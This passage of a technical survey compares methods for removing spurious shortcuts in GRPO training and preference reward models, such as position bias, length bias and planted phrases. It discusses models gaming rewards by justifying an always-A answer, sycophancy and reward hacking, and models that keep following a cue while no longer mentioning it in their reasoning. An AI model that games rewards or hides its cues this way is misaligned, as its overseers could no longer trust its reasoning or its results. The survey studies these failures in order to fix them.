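| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |
| Bonus for a correct regenerated answer | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |

GRPO-CARE raised consistency by 24.5 points over ordinary GRPO and scores on new tasks by 6.7 points. Removing the KL penalty alone accounts for 12.1 points of the first gain and 4.6 of the second, so the bonus helped, but by less than the full gains.

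In the last row of the table, the reference model generated a new answer from the policy's reasoning, and the policy got a bonus if that answer was correct. This produced the most consistent responses, but accuracy was lower than with neither a KL penalty nor a bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noise from sampling the new answers.

On the always-A questions, only responses that chose A could get GRPO-CARE's bonus, because A is always correct. The bonus could favor responses whose reasoning supports A, but it might disappear if the reference model also learned to pick A regardless of the reasoning. The reference model would then assign A a probability near 1 for every response. The cap would make these probabilities equal, every response would get the bonus, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. The bonus would take time to disappear, because the starting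 parameters still make up about 61 percent of the reference model after 1,000 steps.

### Shuffling the options but keeping the reasoning

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ACRE, a method that comes closer to addressing position shortcuts. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it. ACRE then shuffles the options, gives the model its original reasoning and prompts it for a new answer. The second answer helps determine the reward, but the policy update applies only to the original response.

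| Result | Added reward in the best setting |
|---|---|
| Both answers are correct | 1.0 |
| Exactly one answer is correct | 0.9 |
| Both answers are the same wrong option | 0.3 |
| The answers are two different wrong options | 0 |

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 9,200 questions about images and videos. ACRE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than GRPO's on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher on two math benchmarks. In a smaller training run, the extra answer increased computing time by 24 percent.

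The average gain on video comes mostly from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME. The researchers also compared reward settings on MMVU, so the gain there may partly reflect this choice, although even the weakest setting they tried beat GRPO.

The test with shuffled options showed that the model relied strongly on option letters. On MMVU, the model kept the same answer after a shuffle in 31.4 percent of cases before reinforcement learning, 49.8 percent after GRPO and 74.6 percent after ACRE. On TempCompass, the rate was only 17.3 percent even after ACRE. Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C labels a different option, but the model may still choose C because its reasoning named that letter.

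ACRE's rewards would not reliably remove the shortcut of always picking A. Suppose a correct original answer earns 1, A is correct in every training question, and the shuffle always moves the correct option away from A. A model that always picks A gets its original answer right and its answer after the shuffle wrong, for a total of 1.9. A model that solves 70 percent of questions and follows its reasoning both times earns $0.7\times2+0.3\times0.3=1.49$. The model that follows its reasoning would have to solve more than about 94 percent of questions to earn more than the one that always picks A.

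Reducing the 0.9 reward for a single correct answer would help. If it were zero, always picking A would earn 1, less than the solving model's 1.49. But a model could still look up the value listed at A and write reasoning that leads to it. When it saw the same reasoning after the shuffle, it could find that value in its new position and answer correctly, earning the maximum of 2. To prevent this, the model would have to reason through the shuffled question again without seeing its earlier response.

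### How GRPO combines several rewards

An added reward also has to influence the update. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards together before it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the resulting advantage $A$ for a large group:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

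Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the total is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and the rewards' correlations with it are about 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage then depends almost entirely on the reward that varies more.

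Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its quality score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model got a readability score of 0.99 by writing simple English instead of Japanese.

Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

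$$A_g^{\mathrm{MO}}=\sum_i\frac{R_i(q,o_g)-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $o_g$ is one of the outputs. With this method, the same model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for quality. GPT-4o-mini chose its translations over the original model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for ordinary GRPO.

Normalizing each reward separately also cancels any weight the developer gave it beforehand. Doubling a consistency reward doubles both its distance from the mean and its standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same. A developer who wants consistency to count twice as much has to apply the weight after normalization. The reward calculations for different values of $\lambda$ therefore don't apply directly to MO-GRPO.

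Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, distinguish two effects of a high-variance reward. It contributes heavily to the differences between rollouts, and it increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides those differences. In their worked example, one of three rewards has a variance of 14.17, 91.1 percent of the total of 15.55. GRPO uses the same divisor for every rollout in a group, so the division changes the size of the update but not the relative weight of the three rewards.

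Their method keeps those weights but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so a reward no longer dominates the scaling just because its values are large. On four coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged a 51.5 percent success rate with this method, compared with 47.3 percent with GRPO. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues, who ran bandit and translation experiments, tested on planted shortcuts.

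Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a consistency reward has less influence when correctness also varies within the group. Suppose half of the rollouts earn a consistency bonus of 0.5. If all of them are correct, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the advantages of consistent and inconsistent rollouts differ by 2. If half are wrong, independently of consistency, the standard deviation rises to about 0.56 and the difference falls to about 0.89. Once a model has learned to pick A on the always-A questions, correctness no longer varies, so a consistency reward has its full influence, but only on the reasoning that accompanies A.

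If every rollout earns the bonus, subtracting the group mean removes it. So if a model always picks A and always writes matching reasoning, these rewards would not train it to behave differently.

### Training for consistent behavior across prompts

Developers can compare the model's behavior on different versions of a prompt instead of comparing reasoning with an answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which studies questions about images, points out that ordinary GRPO cannot detect disagreement between versions because it normalizes rewards within each version.

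Consistency training is useful only if the behavior it reinforces is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For the spurious-correlation fault, they used restaurant reviews in which certain words predicted the sentiment score. For example, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have scores of 3 or 4 during training, and they reversed this relationship for the test. They used supervised fine-tuning on labeled examples, not reinforcement learning.

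Five of the methods generated new training labels from the model's own responses, such as by selecting its most confident answer or asking it to revise a draft. These methods barely affected the spurious correlation. The fault became less common in half of the 173 runs, as it would by chance, and the average change for each method was under 4 percentage points. This is understandable if the planted word stays in the prompt, because a model that follows the word will tend to do so in every sample, so choosing among its answers provides little information about the right one.

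The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a misleading cue added. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answered the clean one. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model to have matching internal activations on the two prompts. On the spurious-correlation models, BCT reduced the fault by 13.2 points on average, while ACT increased it by 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant. BCT helped in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in 6 of 20, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11 or 12 percent of the time.

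The same methods had much larger effects on other faults. ACT reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the sycophantic models already behaved badly on the clean prompts, so training for consistency reinforced that behavior. The always-A questions pose a similar problem because every multiple-choice question has an option A, so no version is free of the cue.

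### Matching how often a behavior occurs

BCT also discourages the model from mentioning the misleading cue, because it trains the model to copy responses to clean prompts, which don't contain the cue. The model may then continue to follow the cue without mentioning it, which makes the habit harder to detect from its reasoning.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose rewarding only the behavior that should stay the same. For each prompt, their method, RMCT, samples many responses and measures the rate $p_x$ of a chosen behavior, such as picking the answer that a user suggested. It compares this with the rate $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on a reference prompt without the suggestion. A response $y_i$ to the prompt with the suggestion receives

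$$r_{x,i}=-(p_x-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big(T(x,y_i)-p_x\big)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40 percent of the time with the suggestion and 5 percent without it. A response that follows the suggestion gets $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, while one that does not gets $+0.14$. The formula ignores the rest of the response, so the model can still mention the suggestion in its reasoning.

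Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B on questions with a distracting argument for a wrong answer, then tested them for six types of bias on different questions. BCT reduced the bias used in training more than RMCT did. On the other five types, the two methods worked equally well for Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average bias for GPT OSS.

The researchers then looked at the cases where adding the bias changed the model's answer to the biased one. After BCT, both models mentioned the bias in their reasoning much less often. RMCT did not significantly reduce these mentions for any of the five bias types not used in training, and it increased their average for GPT OSS. But it did reduce GPT OSS's mentions of the bias used in training. Imran and colleagues warn that such a reduction can happen when the behavior and the mention usually occur together, because the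 sampled responses then include few examples of one without the other.

RMCT improved the models with 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. However, RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of a question, so one pass through the 64 pairs required 16,384 responses.

The method does not require a clean prompt, so a developer could apply it to answer positions. They could show a question with its answers in four orders, measure how often the model picks the correct value in each, and move all four rates towards their average. But a model that guesses at random would also satisfy this objective, because its rate would be 25 percent in every order, so the developer would also have to reward correctness. The method also needs varied responses. If the model picks A every time, $T$ equals $p_x$ for every response and all the consistency rewards are zero.

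### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares models trained on confounded data with a consistency reward to models trained on rebalanced data with the original reward. Huang and colleagues come closest. They rewarded models for giving the same answer when the options were reordered, but they did not plant a position shortcut or train a control on rebalanced data. Imran and colleagues measured how models respond to misleading prompts, not to a feature that had predicted reward during reinforcement learning.

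Researchers could use the always-A questions to compare changing the reward with changing the data directly. They could train separate copies of the same model with three rewards: the original, one for agreement between the reasoning and the chosen letter, and one for choosing the same value when the model answers a reordered question from scratch. A control group would train on shuffled questions with the original reward. Because reordering also changes the data, another group should see the reordered copies and be rewarded for correctness on them, without the consistency bonus.

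Each group would need the same number of sampled responses and several seeds. Accuracy and the A-rate on shuffled questions would show whether the shortcut remained, especially if the A-rate were measured separately for questions the model can't solve. The researchers should also check whether the model solves the problem in its reasoning or starts from the value listed at A.

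## Reward models learned from preferences: balanced comparisons or a debiased objective

A reward model learns from comparisons, so a developer can remove a bias by changing the comparisons or the training objective. Researchers have compared these two fixes more directly for reward models than for planted shortcuts. In two studies, adding comparisons beat ODIN, an objective-level method, on most measures, but the inventors of the data-level methods ran both tests. The two fixes also behave differently when the unwanted feature carries some real information about quality. For example, when length is informative, penalties that make the reward statistically independent of it can create a bias towards short answers.

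A reward model can learn to reward a spurious feature such as length even when every label is correct, if the better answers also tend to be longer. Annotators may also favor an answer just because it is long, which makes some labels wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this bias as a direct causal link from the spurious feature to the label. A reward model can learn to reward bold text, stock openings and agreement with the user for either reason.

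Several of the studies below use RLHFlow, a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons. The preferred response is longer in about 60 percent of them, so a reward model that only counted words would do better than chance.

### Why comparisons may not separate quality from length

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the reasons for a preference into two parts. Let $S$ be how much better the first response meets the needs of the prompt, and let $A$ be the difference in *artifacts*, features such as length and formatting that don't depend on the prompt. Leaving out random noise, the chance that the first response wins is

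$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\beta_s S+\beta_a A+\alpha)$$

The developer wants a reward model with $\beta_a=0$. But if $A$ always rises in step with $S$, the comparisons can't show whether $\beta_a$ is zero.

Suppose $A=2S$ in every training pair. Reward models that score each pair as $3S$, $S+A$ and $1.5A$ then produce identical scores on all the training data, although the first ignores artifacts and the third ignores quality. They differ on a new pair in which the responses are equally good but one is padded, so that $S=0$ and $A=2$. The padded response has a 50 percent chance of winning under the first model, 88 percent under the second and 95 percent under the third.

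In real data, the correlation is weaker and some short answers win. These exceptions help if the labels are correct, but they don't remove the bias if annotators reward length, because the labels then depend on $A$ and a perfect fit would give $A$ a positive weight.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) adds comparisons between responses written for different prompts. In its causal graph, $S$ depends on the prompt and both responses, the artifacts $A$ depend only on the responses, and the preference label depends on $S$. The open question is whether $A$ also affects the label directly. If it doesn't, changing $A$ while holding $S$ fixed should leave the preference unchanged.

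Suppose annotators prefer answers with bold text. The data include a question about the capital of Australia and one about how long to boil an egg. RRM would add pairs like the second and third below. All the pairs are shown with the question about Australia.

| First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| **Canberra** is the capital of Australia. | It's Canberra. | First wins (original comparison) |
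| It's Canberra. | Boil it for **nine minutes**. | First wins |
| Boil it for **nine minutes**. | About nine minutes. | Tie |

A reward model that relies only on bold text gets the original pair right but the second pair wrong. It also gets the third pair wrong, because it picks a winner where the label is a tie. The reward model in this study takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is better, so the researchers can use 0.5 as the target for a tie.

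For each prompt, the method takes the two original responses and four more from two other randomly chosen examples. This gives 14 new comparisons for each original one: eight in which one response is relevant to the prompt and six in which neither is. Most are too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million comparisons, including the originals. By these figures, the ordinary model was off by that much on roughly a third of the new comparisons it scored.

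RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of comparisons, from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent on difficult chat questions and from 78.5 to 83.9 percent on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in math and coding, where developers could use answer keys instead of a learned reward model.

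The researchers also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the preferred responses. They then added the same phrase at random to new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

The paper argues that training on the added pairs removes the arrow from $A$ to the label. But $A$ covers only features whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt. Consider a reward model that gives relevant responses a high score plus a bonus for length, and gives every irrelevant response zero. It prefers a relevant response to an irrelevant one and scores two irrelevant ones equally, as the added pairs require. It also fits the original comparisons as well as before, so training on the added data doesn't penalize the bonus. RRM therefore relies partly on inductive bias, meaning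 that ignoring length altogether has to be easier for the model to learn than rewarding it only in relevant responses. The results suggest that this happens to some extent. After training with DPO on pairs labeled by the reward model, average response length was 1,723 characters with RRM and 2,416 with the ordinary reward model.

### Changing either length or content

A reward model with the length bonus for relevant answers would fail a more targeted test that compares two relevant responses with the same content but different lengths. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use GPT-4o-mini to write such responses. They sort lengths into five bins and make two kinds of edit. *Content-fixed* edits change the length but keep the meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. *Length-fixed* edits keep the length in the same bin but change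 the content, for instance by removing some details and elaborating on others. A classifier checks whether the meaning stayed the same.

The method starts with a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and looks for comparisons that the model seems to decide by length. Suppose the model scores a 200-word response, $A$, above an 80-word response, $B$. It then scores $A'$, a version of $A$ cut to about 80 words. If $A'$ scores below $B$, the preference has flipped. A comparison counts as biased if more than half of such edits flip the preference. By this test, 47 percent of 49,861 comparisons were biased.

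For each biased comparison, the method adds training pairs in which $B$ beats $A'$ and pairs in which the original $A$ beats $A''$, a version with worse content and about the same length. Without the second kind of pair, a model could learn little more than to prefer the response that GPT-4o-mini did not shorten. The final set contains 412,286 pairs.

These labels depend heavily on the reference model. Kim and colleagues selected comparisons in which the original label favored the longer response, then discarded the labels and scored the responses again. If the reference model scores a shortened response below the other one, the new label favors the response that the original annotator rejected. The new label is right if length had misled the annotator, but wrong if the edit removed something useful that the classifier missed, or if the reference model gave the edited text a lower score because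 of its style.

The researchers tested their reward models on human comparisons in which the preferred response was much shorter. An existing OpenLLaMA-3B reward model was right on 24.9 percent of them. Full retraining on the new pairs raised this to 49.3 percent, while updating only a small set of added parameters left it at 24.8 percent.

Guessing would get about 50 percent of these comparisons right. The retrained model had therefore lost its strong preference for the longer response, but it hadn't learned to recognize when the shorter one was better. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 50.6 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the original. Even so, a policy trained with the new reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 19.0 percent for a policy trained with the old one. Removing a strong bias can evidently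 help a policy even when the reward model remains inaccurate on difficult comparisons.

### Counterfactuals that set the weights

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also edits responses, but uses the edits to decide how much weight to give each original comparison. This makes it a data-level fix, even though it modifies the training loss. Simple rules remove formatting, repetition or flattering phrases from the preferred response. For math and code, the rules must preserve every number, and an edit is valid only if enough of the original wording remains.

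At each training step after a short warmup, DynaCF measures how much the edits change the current reward model's preference. Let $m_i$ be the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m_{i,k}$ be the same margin after edit $k$. With $K_i$ valid edits, the sensitivity $s_i$ and the weight $w_i$ are

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\Big(|m_i-m_{i,k}|+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_{i,k}<0]\Big),\qquad w_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i)$$

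The term with $\mu$ adds to the sensitivity when an edit reverses the preference. Suppose a comparison has a margin of 0.5 and two edits reduce it to 0.4 and 0.1. The average change is 0.25, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.75. If another comparison has a margin of 1.0 and its edits reduce it to 0.6 and −0.2, the average change is 0.8 and the second edit reverses the preference, so the weight is below 0.2.

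On RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in content and style, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 69.0 to 73.1 percent overall and from 41.3 to 50.0 percent on the hardest part. The gains were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose overall accuracy rose from 72.2 to 74.2 percent.

Accuracy depended on when the researchers took the measurements. Computing the weights once, before training, gave 66.4 percent, which was lower than ordinary training. Computing them once after the warmup gave 67.7 percent. Before training, the reward model hasn't yet learned to rely on formatting, so measurements taken then can't show which comparisons will teach it to.

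The researchers also tried training on the edited responses directly, by adding a loss that trained the model to score each edited response above the rejected one. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 percent to 74.4 with a small weight on this loss and to 73.8 with a larger one. The differences are small, but they suggest that edited text can be more useful for detecting a shortcut than as training data. This doesn't contradict the results of Kim and colleagues, who used a language model to write the edits and kept only those that changed a preference.

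Like other reweighting methods, DynaCF can't supply a combination of features that the data lacks. If the preferred response were longer in every comparison and the reward model relied equally on length in all of them, DynaCF would lower every weight by the same factor, leaving their relative sizes unchanged. The method also edits only preferred responses, so it can miss shortcuts in rejected ones.

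A reward model for images can take a broader shortcut and ignore the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models, each on one of three datasets of questions about images. Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent on held-out data from the same source and 68.1 percent on the other two datasets. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered same-source accuracy by only 1.2 points.

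In the POVID dataset, the developers made the rejected responses by inserting false details into correct ones. These details often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a model could recognize them from the text. A text-only reward model scored 99.5 percent on POVID. When the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the test sets, the accuracy of text-only models fell only slightly. Balancing length alone would therefore have left most of the shortcut in place.

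Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and use it to find comparisons that can't be judged from text alone. Giving these comparisons more weight raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. As with DynaCF, only the weights change, not the comparisons or their labels. The developer has to know that a good judge would need the image, but doesn't have to identify each misleading phrase.

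### A separate score for length

ODIN, a method from 2024, changes the training objective. It gives the reward model two outputs, called heads, one meant to score quality and the other length. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the comparisons while pushing the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to be correlated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

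ODIN's length head can capture the part of annotators' preferences that length predicts. If longer responses win more often, the sum of the length and quality scores can still fit the data without the quality score tracking length. The method needs no new text, since a program can count the words. But word counts don't separate a preference for length itself from a preference for what the extra words contained, and ODIN moves both into the length score to the extent that they correlate with length.

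### Matching reward distributions

The causal reward model of Wang, Zhao and colleagues applies the same idea to any feature that the developer can measure. Its goal is *counterfactual invariance*. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been if the spurious feature had the value $z$. The reward $r$ is invariant if

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

For length, this means the reward should stay the same if the response were shorter or longer but otherwise equivalent. The method enforces statistical independence between the reward and the feature, which can be checked on existing data without creating such responses.

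To do this, the method sorts responses into $M$ bins, such as short, medium and long, and compares the distributions of rewards in each pair of bins. The measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It takes a large family of smooth functions, computes the average of each function in both bins, and finds the function for which the averages differ most. The MMD is zero when the distributions match. With a suitable family of functions, it can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. The full training loss is

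$$-E\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r))$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the bins more alike but may fit the comparisons less well.

The researchers tested two versions. The *unconditional* version compares all responses across bins. The *conditional* version compares preferred responses only with preferred ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones, which allows long responses to have higher rewards on average if annotators prefer them more often.

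In one test, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred response in 80 percent of comparisons and in the rejected response in the other 20 percent. They trained policies on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7 percent of prompts. That share fell to 62.6 percent with the unconditional version and 19.8 percent with the conditional one.

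### Several features, or none

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* presents PRISM, which addresses several shortcuts at once. Its theory represents a shortcut as a set of transformations, such as lengthening a response or making its tone more formal. A *group-invariant kernel* measures the similarity between two responses by averaging over all their transformed versions, so transforming either response doesn't change the result.

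Computing this average for real text is impractical, so PRISM uses measured features. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. PRISM then measures how similar the two responses in a comparison are on these features and requires a slightly larger reward margin when they are alike. At the settings used, this requirement raises the comparison's influence on the reward margin by at most about 5 percent for two responses with equal rewards and identical features. PRISM also penalizes any correlation between the reward and each feature.

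PRISM's reward scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. PRISM scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench, versus 84.7 percent for an ordinary model on the same 8-billion-parameter base. However, the features GPT-4o rated include helpfulness and creativity. Developers usually want the reward to increase with helpfulness, so strongly penalizing that correlation could remove part of what the reward model should learn.

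*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts without naming any feature. The reward uses only the first part, which a penalty encourages to keep as little information as possible. A second network learns to predict annotators' preferences from the second part. Training reverses this network's gradient before updating the rest of the model, so that the second part becomes less useful for predicting preferences. A further term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

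The researchers intend the second part to hold features such as length. But when comparisons are confounded, length predicts the preferences, so the reversed gradient pushes it out of the second part. The requirement to preserve information can then push it into the first part, where the reward can use it. The penalty on the first part discourages unnecessary information, but it may not remove length, which helps fit the confounded labels. Yang, Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM reduced sensitivity to length and sycophancy in math and dialogue, so the split can work in practice. The objective alone doesn't guarantee this, for the same reason that comparisons alone can't distinguish $3S$ from $1.5A$.

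### When length says something about quality

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes a needed step or a warning. Length then correlates with quality even if annotators judge only quality. A reward that measures quality correctly will also correlate with length, although adding filler to a response wouldn't change its score.

Using a penalty to remove this correlation distorts the reward by making it favor the shorter of two equally good responses. Let quality $S$ and length $L$ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The score $S-0.5L$ is then uncorrelated with length. If two responses are equally good but one is 2 standard deviations longer, $S$ is the same for both, but $S-0.5L$ is 1 point lower for the longer one, so the model gives it only a 27 percent chance of winning.

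ODIN and PRISM both penalize correlation, so both carry this risk if the penalty is strong enough. PRISM's near-zero correlation with length shows that the penalty worked as designed, but only a test on edited responses would show whether the reward model treats padded and concise answers with the same content equally.

The unconditional MMD penalty has a similar problem. Of the responses with the planted phrase, 80 percent are preferred, compared with 20 percent of those without it. A reward that gave every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 would average 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it, so the penalty would penalize this reward even though it does not depend on the phrase. If the reward depends only on the label and the phrase, just two solutions make the reward distributions with and without the phrase identical. One gives every response the same score, and the other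 gives preferred responses with the phrase the same score as rejected responses without it.

The conditional version allows the correct reward, because that reward is 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one, with or without the phrase. This may help explain why the conditional version reduced the use of the phrase much more. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the conditional version did not always work better.

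Another experiment used product, restaurant and film reviews in which every positive review in the training data was linked to a particular concept, such as food. The table gives averages over the three concepts tested in each dataset. Accuracy is the percentage the trained policy classified correctly among reviews that mention the concept. Bias is the size of the concept's effect on predictions, so lower is better.

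| Reviews | Ordinary reward: accuracy | Bias | Unconditional: accuracy | Bias | Conditional: accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants | 70.1 | 13.9 | 97.7 | 3.8 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB films | 73.9 | 18.2 | 88.0 | 11.7 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 9.9 | 65.3 | 2.3 | 82.4 | 1.8 |

The conditional version reduced average bias the most on all three datasets, but on films it also cut accuracy by 16 points. A reward can therefore get worse even as its bias score falls. The researchers leave explaining this trade-off to future work.

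Counterfactual text handles an informative feature better in principle. If a response is lengthened without changing its content, the reward model can learn that the added length doesn't matter without removing the overall correlation between length and quality. But it is hard to decide what counts as content. An extra example may be padding to an expert but useful to a beginner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

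RRM keeps the original comparisons between relevant responses, so a reward model can still learn that longer answers are sometimes better, but it can also learn an unwanted bonus for length. RRM may also discourage some useful features that don't depend on the prompt. Clear grammar improves an answer to any question, but RRM labels a clear irrelevant response and a garbled irrelevant response as a tie.

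### Augmentation compared with ODIN

Two of the studies tested added comparisons against ODIN. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used DPO to train policies from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model, and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B, trained policies with reinforcement learning, and compared the policies' answers with Llama 2 7B Chat's. The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations.

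| Study | Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Added comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | 33.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues | Win rate (%) | 41.1 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues | MT-Bench score | 7.27 | 8.39 | 8.31 |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues | Average length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,559 | 1,723 |
| Kim and colleagues | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | 19.0 | 12.2 | 37.2 |
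| Kim and colleagues | Win rate (%) | 28.5 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Reward accuracy when the shorter answer is better (%) | 24.9 | 46.3 | 49.3 |

The first study's results are mixed. RRM's length-adjusted win rate was 4.2 points higher than ODIN's, but ODIN scored slightly better on MT-Bench, mainly because of the second turn. The ties between irrelevant responses contributed little. Without them, RRM's length-adjusted win rate fell to 51.7 percent, but its MT-Bench score rose to 8.44, above ODIN's.

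In the second study, the gap between policies was much larger, even though the two reward models differed by only 3 points when the shorter answer was better. ODIN's policy had a lower length-adjusted win rate than the supervised model it was trained from, which scored 17.0 percent. In the first study, ODIN had improved on the ordinary reward model by almost 15 points. This difference suggests that ODIN's performance depends heavily on the base model, the training method or the implementation, so one comparison on a small model can't establish that augmentation is generally 25 points better.

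Using the same base model also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because Kim and colleagues' method benefits from hundreds of thousands of edits by GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model than the one they train, while ODIN needs only the measured length. A fairer test of the objective would give both methods the edited responses, or measure how much accuracy each gains for the same cost.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports the opposite ranking. Policies trained with PRISM, an objective-level method, had higher win rates than those trained with RRM or ODIN. PRISM also scored higher than RRM on RewardBench, 87.8 percent to 84.2, but the two reward models have different base models. Each improved on an ordinary reward model with the same base model as its own, PRISM by 3.1 points and RRM by 3.5. The results in each of the three papers favor its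 own method, and none of them settles whether changing the data or the objective works better in general.

### The information each method needs

More than one reward can fit the same ordinary comparisons, so every repair has to add information or make an assumption about which reward is right. The methods differ more in what they add or assume than in whether they change the data or the objective.

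| Method | Side | What the developer must name | Added information or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Data | Nothing specific | Which prompt each response was written for, and that irrelevant responses tie |
| Counterfactual length augmentation | Data | Length | Edited responses and a reference model's preferences between them |
| DynaCF | Data | Broad types of surface feature | Rules for edits that should not change quality |
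| Multimodal reweighting | Data | The kind of input that a shortcut ignores | A reward model that cannot see images |
| ODIN | Objective | Length | A quality score should be uncorrelated with length |
| Causal reward model | Objective | Any measurable feature | The reward should be independent of it, overall or within preferred and rejected responses |
| PRISM | Objective | Several measurable features | Counts, ratings from a language model, and no correlation with the reward |
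| CausalRM | Objective | Nothing specific | The training terms will separate causes of preference from other features |

Unlike Group DRO, none of these methods requires people to label each example's group, but the causal reward model's bins serve a similar purpose as those labels. A program can assign responses to bins by length. For demographic features, the researchers searched the text for a predefined list of terms and sorted the results into 60 bins. This search can miss indirect references.

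When a program can edit a feature without changing the meaning, as with Markdown formatting, counterfactual text is the most direct test because it isolates the reward model's response to that feature. Editing a feature like tone may also change the meaning, so a penalty on a measured score may be easier to apply. The developer should then check, on pairs of equal quality, that the reward favors neither more nor less of the feature, since too strong a penalty would favor the blunter or shorter response. Methods that don't require the developer to specify a feature can cover unnoticed shortcuts, but their assumptions are harder to check because the shortcuts are unknown.

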